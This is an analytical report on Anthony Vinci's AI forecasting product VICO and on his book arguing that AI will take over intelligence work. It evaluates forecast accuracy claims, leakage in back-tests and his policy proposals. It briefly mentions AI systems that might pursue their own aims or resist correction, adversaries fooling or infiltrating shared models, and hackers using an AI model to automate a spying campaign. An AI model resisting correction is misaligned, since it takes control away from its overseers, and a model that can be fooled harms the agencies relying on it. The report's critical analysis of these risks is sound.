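Vinci told Boitnott that a 20 percent chance and a 35 percent chance can lead to very different decisions. A hedge fund might change a trade, for example. It is hard to find out which forecast was right.

VICO uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

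Suppose the true chance of an event is 35 percent. One forecaster says 35 percent and another says 20 percent.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.2275 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |

The average gap is only 0.0225, the square of the forecaster's 0.15 error. On any single question the worse forecaster will probably look better, because 65 percent of the time the event does not happen and the 20 percent forecast is closer to zero. It would take roughly 160 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

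The gaps between good forecasters can be smaller still. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a low one means little unless another forecaster has answered the same questions or the scorer has adjusted for difficulty.

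### Does VICO beat the markets?

TechBullion says that VICO's forecasts "regularly outperform" prediction markets in back-tests, as well as most experts. It gives no scores, dates or number of questions, and no public set of resolved VICO forecasts has been found. By contrast, Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports an average score of 0.135 for Good Judgment against 0.159 for Polymarket over 1,756 daily forecasts about US interest rates, though Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result.

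In a back-test, a system "forecasts" events that have already happened and is supposed to use only information available beforehand. But the outcome may be in a language model's training data, or a search may return an article written afterwards. Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several claims of AI matching superforecasters relied on back-tests with these problems. In one case, an AI system narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 old questions, but the result did not hold up on a different set. VICO may have avoided these problems, but outsiders can't check unless it publishes its method.

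The more convincing tests use questions whose answers nobody yet knows. VICO's name doesn't appear in any of the 2026 tests found for this report, though some entrants are anonymous. The tests do show that a company could plausibly have built a very good AI forecaster by now.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that in July several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running public test. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Metaculus avoids the first problem by using current human forecasters. In its latest results, published on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale,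 a gap well within chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

The same results show how much AI forecasters vary in skill. A team made up of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind the professionals. VICO's competitors have also been more willing than VICO to have their accuracy measured. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a public tournament. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot had come third in the spring.

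Beating a market is harder than matching people. On half of ForecastBench's questions, entrants can see a recent price from a market or forecasting site. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The count includes many basic models, so it is a poor guide to the best systems. One of the best, from Cassi AI, scored 0.022 better than the market, about the same as the gap in the example above. That difference was significant if tested alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research (2026), was similarly discouraging about general-purpose models.

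A system can also score well by using market prices. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models do little better than answering 50 percent every time. They improve greatly when given the price, but would do better still by copying it. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions and found it level with the market, and according to the system's own explanation, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If market prices are among VICO's 150,000 sources, part of its accuracy may come from the traders it claims to outperform. It would then be less useful for questions that have no market, where customers need it most.

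Some AI forecasters seem to beat markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that the founder of one startup turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes the story. But a trader can pick out the few prices that look wrong and ignore the rest, while VICO claims a better score across the questions it tests.

VICO may have trouble keeping any lead it has. Alexander wrote in November that specialised forecasters were only about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. VICO's customers may still pay for speed, convenience and a service inside the Bloomberg Terminal, especially since a team of human superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

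The Simulator is probably the least tested part of the product. It answers conditional questions, such as how likely a recession becomes if tariffs rise. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer can mislead a decision-maker. For example, a government might raise tariffs because the economy is already weak. Recessions would then tend to follow tariffs even if the tariffs didn't cause them. The institute is working on a better test of conditional forecasting and, as of November, expected results within a few months.

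## What does he say about AI and intelligence?

Vinci argues that AI will soon do most intelligence work and that ordinary citizens will have to do some of it themselves. He has a commercial interest in the first claim because VICO sells automated analysis. "I am putting into practice what I preach," he told Kalb.

He is still based mainly at CNAS, as a fellow in its technology and national security programme. He is probably still a fellow at George Mason University's National Security Institute too. A May 2026 entry on the institute's *Anthony Vinci In The News* page calls him a "CTC Fellow", though the page is carelessly edited and also wrongly credits him with a review of his own book.

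His role at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has probably ended. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed him on the technology committee of MITRE's board of trustees while he was working at an investment fund, but his current CNAS biography doesn't mention the role. The biography does list him as a senior advisor at Squire Patton Boggs. The firm offers clients his advice on AI adoption, defence innovation and national security risk. He does not appear to be a lawyer, as the firm lists no law degree for him.

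### From one revolution to four

Vinci set out his core argument in an August 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which CNAS's *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2020) excerpts. People have always spied on people, he wrote, and better tools never replaced the human spy. He expected AI to change that. Machines would start to use intelligence, make decisions with it and become targets themselves. If software decides where an enemy's drones will fly, for example, an intelligence agency needs to know what the software will do, probably sooner than an analyst can write a report. Vinci thought nobody could stop this change, so US agencies had to embrace it or lose their lead.

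Five years later, Vinci (2025) built a larger argument around this claim in *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, published by Henry Holt in October. The book divides modern American intelligence into four periods.

| Revolution | What changed | What Vinci says caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | The US created its first centralised intelligence agency, the Office of Strategic Services | The war |
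| Cold War | The US set up the CIA and other permanent, professional agencies | The Soviet Union and its intelligence service, the KGB |
| After September 2001 | Agencies began to share more, and intelligence spread to departments such as the Treasury | Al Qaeda, and the spread of the internet and mobile phones |
| Now | AI takes over much of the work, and intelligence reaches into everyday life | China and AI |

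Explaining the third revolution, he told the electronic-warfare podcast From the Crows' Nest that the Cold War intelligence agencies had become so good at keeping secrets that they kept them from each other, which let Al Qaeda evade them.

Vinci said in a 2026 episode of the One Decision podcast, *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous*, that an enemy and a new technology drove each of these revolutions. In his interviews, however, he names a technology only for the last two, so the pattern is less regular than it sounds. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), says in his favourable review, *From OSS to AI*, that historians generally accept the first three periods. He adds that specialists will already know much of the thesis from sources such as Amy Zegart's 2022 book *Spies, Lies and Algorithms*.

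The argument about the fourth revolution has two premises and two conclusions:

1. AI can now collect and analyse intelligence, and rivals will use it, so machines will increasingly spy on machines.
2. China and other rivals now target companies and ordinary people as well as governments.
3. Agencies must therefore automate most of their work and pay more attention to economics, science and technology.
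4. Citizens must also do some intelligence work, because agencies cannot protect everyone and would endanger free speech if they tried.

### Machines that spy on machines

Vinci thinks AI does the analyst's job, whereas earlier software only arranged the data. He cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Chinese hackers used its software to automate 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. He also compares intelligence to finance, where some hedge funds began trading with computers in the 1980s and their competitors had to follow.

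The hedge fund comparison explains why agencies will feel pressure to automate, but it gives less reason to trust the results. Competition will do less to correct an agency's mistakes than a fund's, because a fund with bad software soon loses money, while an agency may not discover the problem for years.

In a late 2025 interview on From the Crows' Nest, Vinci predicted that within five years AI would play some part in at least 90 percent of intelligence work. He later proposed the goal of having AI *do* 90 percent of it within a few years. The prediction is easy to meet, since even using AI to translate one document counts as playing some part. Meeting the goal would transform the agencies. According to Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026), AI would handle everything from collection to distribution, and senior analysts would check its reports as they now check junior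 colleagues' work.

However, senior analysts learned to check reports by writing them, and fewer people would write them under this plan. At *New Frontiers in Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel in late 2025, Vinci answered that children still learn long division although they have calculators. Analysts would likewise practise analysis so that they could explain events to a president. But a calculator is almost never wrong. Someone whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes needs to be very good at analysis, and it is hard to see how a few training exercises would be enough.

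Two other panellists expected people to keep a larger role. Rebecca Weiner, who runs intelligence for the New York police, doubted that AI would begin to displace analysts' judgement in the next year or two, "or maybe five". Her officers had recently dealt with a fake Islamic State magazine that threatened polling places, and spotted the fraud because it contained Al Qaeda material. (A current AI system might well have noticed that too.) Robert Cardillo, Vinci's former director at NGA, wanted machines to work out what happened, where and when, and people to work out why and what would come next. Vinci said he used to agree, but AI had improved so fast that he now expected it to show creativity and some intuition soon.

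Vinci accepts that AI makes errors and invents facts. He replies that people make errors too, and that some of them are moles or saboteurs, so agencies should decide how much risk they can tolerate and start using the technology. That is a good answer to anyone who wants AI to be perfect before agencies use it. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes more than human analysts do, so an enemy who learned how to fool the model could fool every office that used it. Vinci expects machines to become targets, and he has warned that hostile states could infiltrate the AI systems the public uses. In his interviews he does not explain how an agency would detect infiltration of its own AI systems.

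He does expect one human job, that of the case officer, to become more valuable. Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6 who co-hosts One Decision, suggested that spies would still want to talk to the person who designed an enemy's system, and Vinci agreed. He added that as fakes spread, people may trust only those they meet in person, so agencies may need many more case officers.

### China and the ordinary target

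Vinci says China cannot yet match the United States in a direct military or political contest, so it competes where America is less prepared. To explain the Chinese approach, he tells an old intelligence story about three countries that want sand from a beach. The Americans study it with a billion-dollar satellite. The Russians land commandos from a submarine to fill a cup. The Chinese send a thousand tourists to lie on the beach and wring out their towels when they get home. He admits the story is "a little loose".

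A difference in how the two countries collect data helps explain why AI might favour China. US agencies mostly collect what they need to answer particular questions and try to avoid Americans' private data, while China collects as much as it can and sorts it later. Sorting used to take the most work, and AI greatly reduces that work.

Vinci's strongest example is Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers aligned with China who broke into American telecommunications companies and took data on a large part of the population. Others are more speculative, such as his prediction that China will eventually use video games to influence people. He points out that Chinese owners hold all of Riot Games and 40 percent of Epic Games, which makes this possible but isn't evidence that anyone has done it.

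Vinci worries most about what he calls "hacking minds". An advertisement shows everyone much the same message, but a chatbot can hold a long conversation with someone, learn what they care about and adapt. He compares this to how a case officer slowly wins over a source. The danger would be greatest if an authoritarian state owned the chatbot or had secretly taken control of it.

He also sees an advantage for the West. Chinese models learn largely from Western text, and he thinks they absorb Western assumptions that censors will struggle to remove. Blocking the subject of Tiananmen Square is much easier than removing a general sympathy for liberty. He offers no test of this idea, and a model that favours liberty in the abstract could still help a government spy on its citizens.

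Some readers think Vinci exaggerates the threat. In *The Vinci Code*, Keen introduces an interview with him by describing his argument as layers of Cold War paranoia, and says "I'm not buying it." Gerstell objects that the book calls China an "existential threat" but does not explore how America also trades with China and has to cooperate with it. That trade gives American agencies opportunities to collect intelligence and makes their operations more delicate.

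Vinci was more careful on One Decision, and what he said there answers much of Gerstell's complaint. He called himself a China hawk, but said that when economies are so closely linked, "all weapons are grenades and not bullets". If the US cut off China's semiconductors, for instance, China might develop its own faster, or the world might fall into recession. He thought some economic integration lowered the risk of total war, and he worried about what would happen if the two countries no longer needed each other.

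He applies less of this caution to AI. He argues for moving fast because China will automate its intelligence, so America must do it first and better. Chinese officials can say the same about America, and then neither side has much reason to slow down and check that its systems work. Vinci hopes that good intelligence prevents wars, because leaders see trouble coming and have time to avoid it. That may be right where AI gives a leader an earlier warning. But he also expects machines to watch and react to each other faster than people can follow, which would leave leaders with less time.

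### What agencies should do, and what they did in 2026

Vinci wants to move people and money from political and military questions towards economics, science and technology. He cites reports that China employs 100,000 people to collect openly available scientific and technical information, and says America has far fewer. In the book, he suggests a National Economic Defense Center to coordinate the government's economic intelligence.

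According to Keen's summary, America must develop capabilities in "economic espionage", a term that could cover stealing trade secrets for American companies. On One Decision, Vinci described a milder aim. He wanted agencies to understand foreign economies and technologies well enough to advise presidents and generals.

He also wants agencies to share far more with companies and nonprofits. He said this was probably "the hardest nut to crack", because these organisations employ foreign nationals, and an adversary may have leverage over some of them.

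By September 2026 the agencies were moving closer to Vinci's position on AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June had ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. The NSA planned a new centre for AI, and reportedly another for China, and expected to finish reorganising in January 2027. The CIA had rebuilt its digital directorate and opened an office to deal with companies, and that office had already approached Amazon and Google. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to "take smart risks" and correct course along the way, which is close to Vinci's advice.

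The changes Collins describes are organisational, and she gives no figure for how much intelligence AI produces. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Vinci, who told Kalb in 2025 that NGA's director had said the agency was publishing reports that "no human hands have touched". This suggests that some products can be fully automated, but it doesn't show what share of the agency's work they make up. Collins's account doesn't confirm that machines now mostly spy on other machines, and none of the changes she describes gives citizens a role.

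### Citizens as intelligence officers

Gentile (2026), whose review shares the title of Vinci's book, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, considers the appeal to citizens the book's central purpose. Vinci wants schools and nonprofits to teach people to compare sources and to recognise when somebody is collecting their data or trying to manipulate them. His model is cybersecurity. Hardly anyone had heard of it in 1993, and now ordinary office workers know to look out for phishing emails. He concedes that companies had a financial reason to teach people to protect computers, and have less reason to teach them to protect their minds.

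His main safeguard is to keep federal agencies out of it as far as possible. He doesn't want the CIA or FBI to censor even disinformation planted by a foreign service, and he approved of closing a federal office that countered foreign influence. Agencies would still act against foreign spies and the companies they hire. But an American who spread propaganda for a foreign service would keep the right to speak, and private groups would warn the public where the material came from. Vinci likes the corrections users write on X, though he would prefer a system that no company controlled.

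This deals with censorship by the state, but citizens can also harm each other. Weiner remarked at CFR that the Constitution restrains the government but not private companies. It does not restrain volunteers either. If a private group wrongly calls someone a foreign agent, that person may lose friends or a job and have no official to appeal to. Vinci's plan needs a way to correct such mistakes, but he does not describe one in his interviews.

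Gerstell quotes the book's line that "we must all become spies" and says nobody could object if it means being more watchful about surveillance, data privacy and cyber risks. He is less sure that giving individuals more of the burden of national security is desirable, realistic or likely to work. Vinci sometimes means more than watchfulness. He praises Bellingcat, a website whose contributors investigate war crimes, and has suggested using people's phones to help detect attacking drones. If phones fed a national warning system, the government would presumably receive the data, and it would be much harder to limit federal agencies' involvement.

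Dearlove found the spread of espionage into daily life "very, very frightening". He thought the public could be trained, but only if a government was willing to lead it, and he expected considerable resistance.

### AI weapons and AI strategists

In October 2025 *Esquire* published an extract from the book under the title *Singularity War*. According to Briefly's summary, *Why Future Battles Will Be Fought by AI-Driven Weapons and AI Strategists*, the extract begins with two fighter jets in a mock dogfight over the California desert. AI flies one of them, the X-62A, with a human on board only as a backup. Vinci argues that AI will go on to plan and direct combat as well as carry it out.

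The dogfight is better evidence for AI pilots than for AI strategists. A pilot in a mock fight has one opponent and soon knows who won, while a strategist has to judge what an enemy will tolerate and when to stop, often without a clear result for months. Project Maven is perhaps a closer example, because Vinci, who says he served on its executive team, says it led to automating the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

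Vinci's CNAS colleague Paul Scharre had already written about a "singularity" in warfare, the point at which battle moves too fast for people to keep up. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre presents this mainly as a danger, because wars could escape human control. Vinci expects the same change but argues that it is a reason to adopt AI sooner. He told Kalb that the US military would soon fight mainly with drones and other autonomous systems.

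Later, in September 2026, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (McKay, 2026, *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently*). This supports Vinci's view that autonomous weapons will become central to the armed forces, but it has little bearing on whether AI will also choose the strategy.

### Regulation and human control

Vinci gave his clearest views on regulation in *It's the job of the state to secure society*, a May 2026 Atlantik-Brücke interview. He thought America's relatively open approach would probably produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) sooner than a closed one. He also saw "immense downsides", including total surveillance and new forms of warfare. He expected Washington to start regulating soon and perhaps to limit public access to the most powerful features.

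Vinci thinks intelligence agencies should help assess what damage a new AI model could do before it is released. He suggested that the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, judge the hacking risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. He also thinks governments should be able to use such models themselves and restrict access by the public or other countries, as they do with bioweapons.

The NSA would have mixed motives in that position, because it might want to use the same hacking ability it was assessing, and Vinci did not say who would check its judgement. The proposal also conflicts with the hope he described to Kalb, that ordinary people will have tools as powerful as those of intelligence agencies. He could reconcile the two by restricting only dangerous features, such as help with cyberattacks, and leaving forecasting and research tools open. But dangerous features would be hard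 to separate from useful ones, because a model that is good at helping owners find weaknesses in their software is also good at helping attackers find them.

In his interviews, nearly all the dangers Vinci describes come from people and governments misusing AI, or from the speed at which it works. He says little about AI systems that might pursue aims of their own or resist correction. Atlantik-Brücke asked him whether anyone today would have the time and authority to do what Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. Vinci answered that some decisions, at least tactical ones, already happen too fast for that. He thought AI could help by rehearsing unlikely crises, though he admitted that this was "not foolproof". Rehearsal would help most with failures that somebody had thought of, but Petrov had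 only minutes to judge one that the system's designers had missed.
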